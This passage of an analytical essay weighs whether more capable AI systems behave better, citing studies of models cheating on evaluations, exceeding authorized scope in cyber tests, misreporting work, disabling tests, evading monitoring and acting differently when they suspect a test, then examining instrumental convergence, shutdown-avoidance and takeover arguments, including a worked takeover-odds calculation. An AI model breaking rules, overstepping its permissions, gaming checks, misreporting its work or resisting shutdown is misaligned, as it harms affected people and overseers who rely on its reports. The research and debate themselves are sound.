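o3 may have seen the tasks as a game in which finding a loophole counts as winning. The prompt about scientists makes this less likely, although METR admits that the scenario was contrived and that o3 could probably tell. o3 also gave its answers after it had finished working, so it may not have had the user's intention in mind during the work. There is some evidence on this point from a later model, Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Anthropic, its developer, found signs in the model's internal states that it is aware of crossing a line while it does so.

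Later models from other developers cheat too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers exercises in which models had to find hidden data by hacking a simulated system while following a set of rules. Every model sometimes tried to break the rules. When AISI asked the models about it, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time and often said the rules allowed them, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Better understanding might prevent the honest mistakes, but it wouldn't help when a model already knew it was cheating.

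METR also studied unreleased models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in 2026. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an Anthropic agent used a workaround after being told not to, and an OpenAI agent ignored an instruction about which software to use and then erased evidence of how it reached its answer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing. The researchers don't think this is cause for alarm yet, partly because they doubt the models could hide such behavior on a large scale.

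### The genie coefficient

An AI can depart from what someone meant in ways other than cheating on a test. In July 2026, Schneier and Raghavan's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* proposed a more general measure of the gap between what a reasonable person would take a user's request to mean and what the AI does. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality.

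Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two kinds of genie. A Dionysus genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his wish, takes a request too literally. If asked for coffee, it might buy a coffee plantation. A golem genie does what the user wanted but disregards everything else, for example by hacking an airline to book a seat on a full flight.

This distinction is useful for testing optimistic arguments, because greater understanding should reduce failures from taking requests too literally but needn't reduce failures from caring too little about other people. Suppose an old model takes 20 of 100 requests too literally and disregards other people's interests in 5, while its successor takes only 2 too literally but disregards other people's interests in 15. Total failures fall from 25 to 17, even though the second kind has tripled. Schneier and Raghavan want benchmarks to report the two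 kinds separately as well as together.

Their essay describes how to build such benchmarks but doesn't give scores for any model. Each task would include a tempting shortcut that a reasonable person would reject, and some tasks would have no honest solution. Testers would weight each failure by the harm it would cause, and they would check that the model does its job, because otherwise it could get a perfect score by refusing every request. They would also run the same model with different tools and different amounts of freedom, since these affect behavior.

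Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, give the example of an agent that got someone into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's reservations. They say that AI can't yet grasp the unstated context of a request. This seems too strong, because o3 could tell METR that its plan wasn't what the user intended. A model that can do that could probably also explain why people would object to losing their reservations.

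### Reasoning that favors the task

A model's goals can also affect what it concludes about its situation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercises or tried to hide what they did, and it thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. But it found biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

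The biased reasoning was worst in Mythos 5, which kept concluding that its surroundings were simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model without the earlier work, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it didn't stop until the evidence was unambiguous.

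This weakens the hope that understanding will correct an AI's behavior, because here the task seems to have distorted the model's understanding. A more intelligent model might notice the distortion, but it might also come up with more convincing excuses. Anthropic found that one of the programs it uses to check models' reasoning for misconduct would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded it too.

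Two other models responded better to the facts. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized the systems were real, but usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode.

AISI had a similar incident in its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking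 would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models, although the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

### Why later models behave better

Newer Claude models do better on tests of this kind. In an Anthropic exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time.

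The developers changed how they trained the models as the models became more capable, so we can't tell from the percentages whether greater capability made the models wiser, as an optimist might say, or whether the changes in training were responsible.

AISI compared models from several developers and found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat either more or less often. It concluded that cheating depends substantially on the details of each model's training. Results from the Claude models also fit poorly with the idea that ability improves behavior by itself. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 slightly less aligned than the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests after the incidents, Mythos 5 was the most willing to act against outsiders or leave its sandbox, the closed environment meant to limit what a model can reach.

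The best evidence would come from changing the training while keeping ability the same. Anthropic came close to this when it added more exercises in good behavior to a training process and found less biased reasoning on a separate test. But it couldn't find a single cause for the bias in Mythos 5, and it offers better training as a hypothesis for the later improvement.

Greater ability might still help indirectly, if more capable models are better at learning the intended lesson from good training. That is worth testing, but it differs from the claim that a truly intelligent system would behave well, because it depends on developers providing the right training.

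### Models that suspect a test

Newer models may also behave better in tests because they are better at recognizing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from training or from this ability to recognize tests.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) covers AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1. The model considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

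An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test scenarios, testers will see it misbehave in

0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 2.7%

of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its ordinary work, its users will see it misbehave in

0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 20% ≈ 18%

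of comparable situations. The test result would be accurate for the situations the testers created, but it would be a very poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

A model can wonder whether it is being tested without letting that affect what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure such effects by examining a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked an awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made. The figures for three other Claude models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

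peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect on Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 on general release. The experiment used a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

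Fable 5.2 had also done well on similar tasks, cheating about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. At first, peralice thought the grader had wrongly marked some runs as cheating, because the model's account of its work sounded so honest. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. It also exploited flaws in a standard programming benchmark that nobody had designed as a trap.

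peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The added line may also have done more than reveal the test. By telling Fable 5.2 that its behavior mattered, it may have clarified what the user wanted, in which case the lower rate would be an example of a model acting on better understanding. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding a line that says the user cares about honest methods but that nobody will check.

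A model could also look worse than it is because it knows it is being tested. If Mythos 5.2 thinks nothing in a simulation is real, it may take risks there that it would avoid elsewhere. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did something harmful only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. But Mythos 5 had said the same thing about the real internet, so believing it is in a simulation isn't much of an excuse unless a model can tell the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says it is in a simulation.

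Records of ordinary work avoid much of this problem. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked at 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of them, the agent severely misrepresented its success, and severe attempts to evade monitoring were about as common. One agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the set. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them. These rates are low enough to support Barnett's observation that language models usually do what their users meant, but the examples show that agents sometimes fail to act on what they know in real work as well as in artificial tests.

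### Cooperation in economic games

Many optimists also expect a more intelligent AI to see the benefits of cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether models cooperate more when they reason more carefully.

One of their experiments used a public goods game with four players. Each player either keeps some points or puts them into a common fund, which is doubled and divided equally among all four. If a player puts in 100 points, each player gets 50 back, so the contributor loses 50 points and the other three gain 50 each. If all four put in 100 points, each gets back 200, but whatever the others do, each player ends up with more by contributing nothing.

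OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered immediately. When Li and Shirado had it work through five or six steps of reasoning first, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first decision had a similar effect.

They then compared ordinary models with related models built to reason at length. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated. The prisoner's dilemma is a similar game for two players.

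| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 96 | 93 |

The reasoning version cooperated less often in every pair. In another game, models could give up some of their points to punish a player who had treated someone else unfairly. GPT-4o did so 98 times out of 100 and o1 59 times, although reasoning made some other models punish more.

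These results count against the idea that careful thought naturally makes a model more generous. They bear less on the argument that an AI would trade or bargain with us because it would gain by doing so. In a game played only once, a player gives up points by cooperating, so even optimists who appeal to self-interest should expect an AI that cared only about its own points to refuse.

The repeated games are more relevant to that argument, because mutual cooperation can benefit the players over time. Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds of the public goods game. Groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of its contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less and less, and in groups with two of each model, cooperation ended below 50%.

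So the reasoning models did badly even by the standard of self-interest, at least as groups. But Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would be repeated. A model that knew it would meet the same players for a long time might have found it worthwhile to build trust. o1 did contribute more over time when it played with GPT-4o, so it wasn't following a rule never to cooperate.

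The models in these experiments are also much weaker than those of late 2026, and they played for points rather than for anything they had worked for. A model trained to solve problems may treat a prisoner's dilemma as an economics exercise and give the textbook answer, which is to defect, though it might treat a real partner differently.

Differences in cooperation between developers' models are about as large as the biggest effects of reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking cooperated in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, while DeepSeek-V3, which wasn't built to reason at length, cooperated in 3. Reasoning at length doesn't always lead a model to defect, and whether it cooperates seems to depend a great deal on how its developers made it.

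## Do pessimistic arguments have the same form?

Pessimists also make predictions about AIs in general, regardless of how their developers trained them. Their best-known argument, instrumental convergence, is that an AI with almost any final goal would want to survive, keep its goal, get smarter and acquire resources.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that nobody has to program an AI to protect itself, because an AI with almost any goal can make no further progress towards it once destroyed. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he started from microeconomics rather than from guesses about machine psychology. Omohundro called such tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the AI might struggle to resist. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want, but we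 wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom's 2012 version is a limit argument. He expects the prediction to become more useful as AIs get smarter, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it.

### What almost any AI might want

An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi will calculate more if it is still running next year. It therefore has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own existence, and so does an AI with almost any other goal that extends into the future. But Bostrom points out that software can copy itself, so an AI might not mind losing a particular copy.

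The AI will also calculate more digits next year if that is still its goal. Bostrom lists some exceptions. If other agents can inspect its goals, an AI might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal to get deals it would otherwise miss. It might also delete a part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect what it does.

Greater intelligence usually leads to better decisions, whatever the goal. But becoming more intelligent takes time and effort, and an AI with reliable expert advice may not need to. A sea squirt larva uses its brain to find a suitable rock, then digests part of that brain after attaching itself permanently.

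Resources are useful for almost any goal because an AI with advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything. Bostrom argues that even an AI that cared only about its home planet would have a reason to collect resources from the rest of the universe, to build better defenses for the planet. This reason is much weaker for an AI that can't easily travel through space, or whose rivals have already claimed everything within reach. Whether an AI has a reason to collect resources also depends on its goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow describes an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources would delay the milk.

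### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument. In its models, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with some reward. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing moves that earns as much reward as possible.

In a small example, the agent's first move determines which end states it can reach, and it stays in the one it reaches.

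| First move | Possible end states |
|---|---|
| Stay on | A, B or C |
| Shut down | Off |

Suppose the four end states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. The agent shuts down only if Off is worth 4, which is true in 6 of the 24 possible orders. It stays on in the other 18.

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If any assignment of rewards makes the agent shut down, swapping the reward for Off with the reward for A makes it stay on to reach A. Swapping with B or C instead also keeps it on, so for every assignment that favors shutting down, there are three that favor staying on. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the ways of rearranging the rewards, in which the branch with more options can't lose.

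They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it roughly by how well an agent could do on average across many reward functions. If we draw each reward at random between 0 and 1, Off is worth 1/2 on average, while the best of A, B and C is worth 3/4. So staying on gives the agent more power, and is also the better choice for most reward functions.

The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. If we keep the rules but replace the score with an arbitrary reward function, the best policy will usually avoid dying immediately, because dying leaves the player stuck at "game over" and rules out thousands of other outcomes.

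The theorems assume finitely many states and an agent that knows which state it is in and always finds an optimal policy. The main result about shutdown is for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, so it may not apply to agents that give less weight to later rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the optimality assumption and extends the results to many other ways of making decisions.

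But the word "most" still depends on counting every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to choose good rewards. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that these agents would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

### Does the counting predict anything?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how much the conclusion depends on which states we count. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If we replace Off in the example above with ten Dreamland states, there are 13 end states. The best one is in Dreamland in 10 out of 13 cases, so most agents would go there.

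If this prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make AIs harmless. You might object that a real AI wouldn't care which sheep it was counting, so the ten states shouldn't count separately. If so, we also can't infer that an AI will avoid shutdown just because we drew shutdown as one state and everything else as many.

Thorstad also doubts that we can infer what a particular agent is likely to want from the rearrangements. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Helping her comes out best in only 6 of the 24 ways of rearranging these numbers, but this doesn't mean he was lucky not to become a criminal. His upbringing made some values much more likely than others, and an AI's training could do the same.

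*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a version of the argument that avoids the problem with Dreamland. It compares what an agent could bring about from different positions, rather than counting states. An AI that stays on can usually get the same result as shutdown would give by doing nothing, and it can do other things too. So if staying on has no downside, an AI whose goals we know nothing about is more likely to choose it than shutdown. It may even accept some risk to stay on.

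This comparison works when one position offers everything another does and more. Most real choices give up some options to gain others, so we can't always say which position is more powerful. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the other, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. The table shows the chance that each of two agents gets an outcome it likes.

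| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes three of the outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes only one | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants help getting the good one. We need to know something about an AI's goals to predict which position it would choose.

### Random desires

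Gallow finds even less convergence than Tarsney. He lets the AI have preferences about everything, including its own actions, so an AI that loves calculating pi might not want to stop to acquire more computers. If we draw its desires at random and give it a one-off choice between any two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. But a one-off choice leaves out the main reason for wanting resources, which is that they put an agent in a better position for later choices.

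When Gallow looks at series of choices, he does find a bias towards keeping options open. Suppose we offer an AI five prizes, one each day, and the game ends when it takes one. If its desires are random, the first prize is its favorite only one time in five, so it will wait four times out of five.

But wanting more choices isn't the same as wanting to survive. Suppose the AI can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and it gets the same choice again whenever it survives. Most of its possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an AI with random desires will probably play.

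Gallow adds that making an act more likely doesn't make it likely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either. He concludes that biases like these at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

This seems right for AIs with random desires, but nobody is trying to build those. Companies want AIs that get things done, and resources help with most tasks, so the AIs they build may have a stronger bias towards acquiring resources. But companies also want AIs that stay within their budgets and stop when told to. So the prediction depends on evidence about what people will build.

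The pessimistic argument about shutdown may not need a general bias. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if a goal requires an AI to keep running, shutting it down early sets that goal back by definition. This is true of any such goal, but an AI could also have other goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that surviving can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals overall. If an AI assigns a value of 10 to finishing a report and 50 to obeying an order to stop, it has a reason to keep working but a stronger reason to stop.

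### Would a rational AI keep its goal?

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) rejects the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An AI that drops the goal of making paperclips no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take suitable means to it. Similarly, a woman who has been training for a marathon and stops wanting to run one isn't irrational to skip practice the next day.

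This may be correct about what rationality requires, but it tells us less about what an AI would do. As Häggström argues, an AI deciding whether to drop its goal would judge the change by the goal it still has, so it would usually keep that goal even if dropping it would not be irrational. A commenter in the forum thread *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* suspected that the whole dispute was about words. The commenter feared AIs that would want things the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, a desire he would not have casually given up.

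Southan and colleagues' argument matters more for an AI that cares only about the present, because such an AI loses nothing if its goals change later.

Gallow is skeptical of most of Bostrom's list but thinks goal preservation is its most plausible item. Suppose an AI can keep its desires and choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will make it choose A. It could end up with A and its old desires, B and its old desires, or A and new desires. If its current desires are random, each outcome is equally likely to be its favorite, so it keeps its desires two times out of three.

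### From wanting resources to killing people

Thorstad argues that even if the critics are wrong and almost any superintelligence would want more resources, this falls far short of showing that there would be a catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. And very few people who want money or influence want to rule the world. A pessimist has to show that AIs would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity.

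For an AI's desire for resources to end in human deaths, at least four more things have to be true:

1. Its goals are open-ended, so it never has enough.
2. It has enough power to take what people need to live.
3. It has no better option than taking it.
4. It cares little or not at all about what happens to people.

**Open-ended goals.** The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined an AI that turns the planet, including everyone on it, into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Proving one conjecture is a task that ends, so the AI would go this far only if it wanted every possible improvement in its speed or chance of success, rather than settling for a reasonable attempt.

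Grace describes a range of systems that pursue a goal with different degrees of consistency. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees by switching the heating on and off. A system that took every opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees might upgrade the house, pay for research and eventually build a mining empire. Between these extremes, an AI could run a company's strategy roughly as a human manager does, without looking for strange new ways to increase profits. Grace thinks businesses might prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules.

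Limiting what the AI wants may not be enough if it pursues its goal with complete consistency. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to check that it had counted correctly.

This depends heavily on the AI having nothing else to care about, because even very slight concern for people can restrain an AI whose goal is easy to satisfy. Suppose the AI starts with a 1% chance of having miscounted, and each check halves that chance. If it cares only about the count, it never stops, because every check makes a mistake less likely. Now suppose each check also requires taking someone's land, and the AI minds this a millionth as much as it would mind having the wrong number of paperclips. It would stop after 13 checks, because the fourteenth would reduce the chance of a mistake by only about 0.6 in a million.

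Tarsney thinks that predictions of power-seeking are most informative about agents with a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Such power would tempt most agents, unless they could already expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. In a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope to control everything, we may not be able to infer much about what an AI will do from the fact that power is useful.

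Suppose an AI can get 95% of what it wants by obeying the law. A takeover would get it everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so the AI should attempt one only if it thinks the chance of success is above 95%. If obeying the law would get it only 20%, it should attempt a takeover if it thinks the chance is above 20%. Greater intelligence could increase its chance of success, but it could also increase what the AI can get peacefully, so assuming that the AI is very intelligent doesn't settle whether it would attempt a takeover.

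An AI can also gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would go along with any toppings another suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. They couldn't all have that power if they wanted different things and wouldn't give way. Grace adds that even goals that look compatible can conflict over resources. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, red cubes would satisfy them both, but they become rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

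Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to us could kill us as a side effect of its other projects. But a misaligned AI needn't be indifferent. Thorstad points out that an AI that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned but would pose little danger. He thinks pessimists haven't shown that AIs will be misaligned badly enough to accept the disempowerment of humanity.

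As part of his evidence, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research, and it said no, giving sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but not that it would act on that understanding if it were able to carry the plan out. In its tests of o3, METR found that a model can carry out a plan and then recognize that it isn't what the user intended.

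### What Caplan accepted

In 2016 Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of four statements he denied. The first was the orthogonality thesis, including the claim that AIs are not automatically nice, and the second was instrumental convergence. The third was that AIs might gain abilities very rapidly or become far more capable than humans. The fourth was that the first three together make unfriendly AI a critical problem.

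Caplan agreed that AIs aren't automatically nice, although he found the rest of the first statement too full of jargon to judge. He accepted instrumental convergence without reservation, even though Yudkowsky's version included AIs pretending to be friendly until they were almost certain of winning. But he saw no reason to think rapid gains in ability were plausible, and said he would be grateful to have self-driving cars within ten years. Driverless taxis arrived sooner than that, so his general pessimism about progress looks mistaken, though this doesn't show how quickly an AI could overtake us.

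Caplan also denied that the conclusion followed. He argued that no species or group, including humans, is automatically nice, so Yudkowsky needed the stronger premise that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". Caplan found this premise plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and he didn't think the AIs would be any scarier than the un-nice governments we already have.

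A commenter replied that people could easily build a dangerous AI by accident, since every large program has bugs. Programmers usually fix the damage by restarting the machine and restoring a backup, which wouldn't undo damage to the world. This is a good reason to take accidents seriously, but most bugs don't give a program a new goal and the competence to pursue it.

Yudkowsky asked Caplan to specify whether he thought that an AI devoted to making paperclips wouldn't be dangerous even if it was smarter than us, that it would never get much smarter than us, or that nobody would build one unless a government wanted to. Someone who accepts instrumental convergence could hold any of these views.

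Yudkowsky's statement of instrumental convergence described an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible and cared about nothing else. Caplan could agree about what that AI would do without agreeing that anyone was likely to build it. He could accept that resources are useful for most goals while assuming very little about what an AI would want. But he could conclude that people would die only if he also believed that a real AI would want far more than it could get peacefully, care too little about people to hold back, and have a good enough chance of winning to make fighting worthwhile.

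## Is independence from goals what separates sound arguments from unsound ones?

The claim that an AI would want resources depends much less on its goal than the claim that it would kill people for them does. We can check any limit argument, optimistic or pessimistic, for this dependence by changing the AI's final goal, keeping its abilities and situation the same, and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

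### Swapping the goal

Suppose an AI has one of four goals: making as many paperclips as possible, winning as many games of Go as possible, preserving the world's forests, or promoting human welfare. It needs electricity, and two suppliers offer the same contract, one at 5 cents a unit and the other at 8. Whichever goal it has, it should choose the cheaper supplier, since it can spend the savings on wire, faster computers, land or medicine. This conclusion is goal-independent, meaning that it holds for any final goal within a stated wide range. The conclusion that the AI will spend the savings on medicine holds only if its goal is promoting human welfare.

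We have to state the range of goals because the conclusion will nearly always be false for some goal. If the cheaper supplier burns wood from ancient forests, the forest AI will pay 8 cents. We could keep the conclusion true by saying that every AI chooses whatever harms its own goal the least, but then we can't predict which contract it will sign. Tarsney quotes a similar complaint from Gallow. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively with no drawbacks, then power is useful by definition, and the claim that it is useful is uninteresting.

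A goal-independent claim can be about all goals or about most. The stronger version names a set of goals *G* and says:

for every goal *g* in *G*, an AI with goal *g* would do X

The weaker version also needs a weight for each goal, with the weights adding up to 1. It says:

total weight of the goals with which the AI would do X > 1/2

Suppose someone offers the AI a fortune to clear an uninhabited forest. It refuses if it has the forest goal and accepts if it has any of the other three. If each goal has a weight of 25%, 75% of the weight is on accepting. But if a conservation charity is building the AI, we might give the forest goal 70% and the others 10% each, which leaves 30% on accepting. The offer and the goals are the same in both cases, so whether "most" goals lead the AI to accept depends on how we weight them.

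The swap also has to replace all of the AI's goals, not just one. Something can help with most of an agent's goals and still be a bad choice overall, as Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank illustrates.

Some useful conclusions hold for a very wide range of goals. For example, Tarsney discusses the claim that free information never makes an agent worse off on average, because the agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. Suppose a manager gives an AI an instruction with two equally likely meanings. An AI whose goal is to obey scores 10 if it acts on the right meaning and 0 otherwise, so it scores 5 on average by guessing and 10 by finding out first. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, but which needs the manager to keep trusting it, gains from finding out for the same reason. An AI whose plans don't involve the manager neither gains nor loses by finding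 out.

So we have good reason to expect a superintelligence that deals with people to know what they mean, almost whatever it wants.

### Applying the test

The table applies the test to the main conclusions that optimists and pessimists draw.

| Conclusion | Does it survive a change of goal? | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| It knows what we meant | Yes | Enough ability and information |
| It does what we meant | No | A goal that gives it a reason to |
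| It does what is morally right | Only if moral knowledge motivates every mind | Evidence of that, or a moral goal |
| It takes the cheapest means | Yes, if "cost" covers everything its goal counts | A claim about which means is cheapest |
| It trades with us | Yes, where trade is the cheapest means | Evidence that force would get it less |
| It bargains instead of fighting | For goals that resources serve | A deal that both sides can trust |
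| It spares us in case someone repays it | For goals that a payment would serve | A reason to expect payment for sparing us, not for killing us |
| It spares us because we cost so little | No | At least slight concern for us |
| It keeps itself running | For most goals that it has to work towards | No stronger reason to stop |
| It gathers resources | For goals that more resources serve | Gains that exceed the costs and risks |
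| It kills us | No | Too little concern for us, the power to do it, and no better option |

"Trade is the cheapest means" is a claim about the AI's situation, because it depends on how well machines can do our work and how likely the AI is to get away with stealing. Changing the AI's goal from paperclips to Go makes little difference to either. Thompson's prediction that a patient AI would tax people instead of robbing them likewise applies to any goal that human products serve, but only while machines can't replace us. The test checks only how much an argument depends on goals, so an argument can pass it and still be unsound.

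We can't tell from an AI's ability and situation alone whether it would spare us or kill us. Suppose several AIs were equally capable, and each could take over the Earth at no risk. The paperclip AI would have a use for our land and energy. The Go AI might too, if more computers would win it more games, but an AI whose only goal was to beat today's champion would already have achieved it. The forest AI needs very little for itself, but people cut down forests, so it might get rid of us or just stop the logging. The welfare AI would protect us if its idea of welfare was close enough to ours.

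### Claims about every possible mind

Some people claim to know how every superintelligence would turn out. Arbital calls such claims "inevitablist" and gives two examples. One is that an AI built to make paperclips would think about this goal, reject it as stupid, and come to value all sapient life. The other is that any AI, however it is built, will end up pursuing only its own survival.

The first claim is optimistic and the second pessimistic, but a single exception among the huge number of possible designs would refute either. Arbital's page on the space of mind designs suggests that such claims are tempting because we imagine AIs as a strange tribe across the river whose customs we could learn, when the term "AI" covers every possible mind outside the tiny region that humans occupy. Someone who asks why an AI would make paperclips when it wouldn't have any fun doing it is overlooking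 the possible minds that don't pursue fun.

More directly, researchers can write down formulas for agents that would pursue any goal we put in, given enough computing power. If the goal is paperclips, the agent never comes to value sapient life. If the goal is human welfare (assuming someone could define it), the agent never comes to value its own survival for its own sake. These two agents refute Arbital's two examples.

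Nobody could build the agents these formulas describe, because they would have to be larger than the world they act in. The simplest formulas also leave out agents that modify themselves, so they don't rule out that self-reflection changes things. But according to Arbital, there is no apparent reason why it should be possible to build a practical version that pursues welfare but not one that pursues paperclips.

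This counts against universal pessimism as much as against universal optimism. If one possible superintelligence would protect us, then not every possible superintelligence would kill us. Even Yudkowsky limits his prediction of disaster to AIs built with something like current techniques.

We can make a universal claim harder to refute by narrowing the set of minds it covers. *The Veto Variable* does this for shutdown by considering only goals that require the AI to keep running, so its argument needs no assumption about how common such goals are. Tarsney's results about information and power cover only agents that maximize expected utility, meaning they choose whatever gives the best result on average, by their own valuation of outcomes. But the narrower the set, the harder it is to show that a real AI belongs to it. Tarsney himself is skeptical of arguments that any sufficiently optimized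 agent must maximize expected utility.

### Claims about most possible minds

A claim about most minds can be true despite exceptions, but it requires weighting the possible minds. Tarsney chooses weights meant to represent complete ignorance about what an agent wants, so any assignment of values to the possible outcomes is as likely as the same values assigned in a different order. He rules out no ranking of outcomes in advance, but he excludes agents that are indifferent between all outcomes, since they have no goals.

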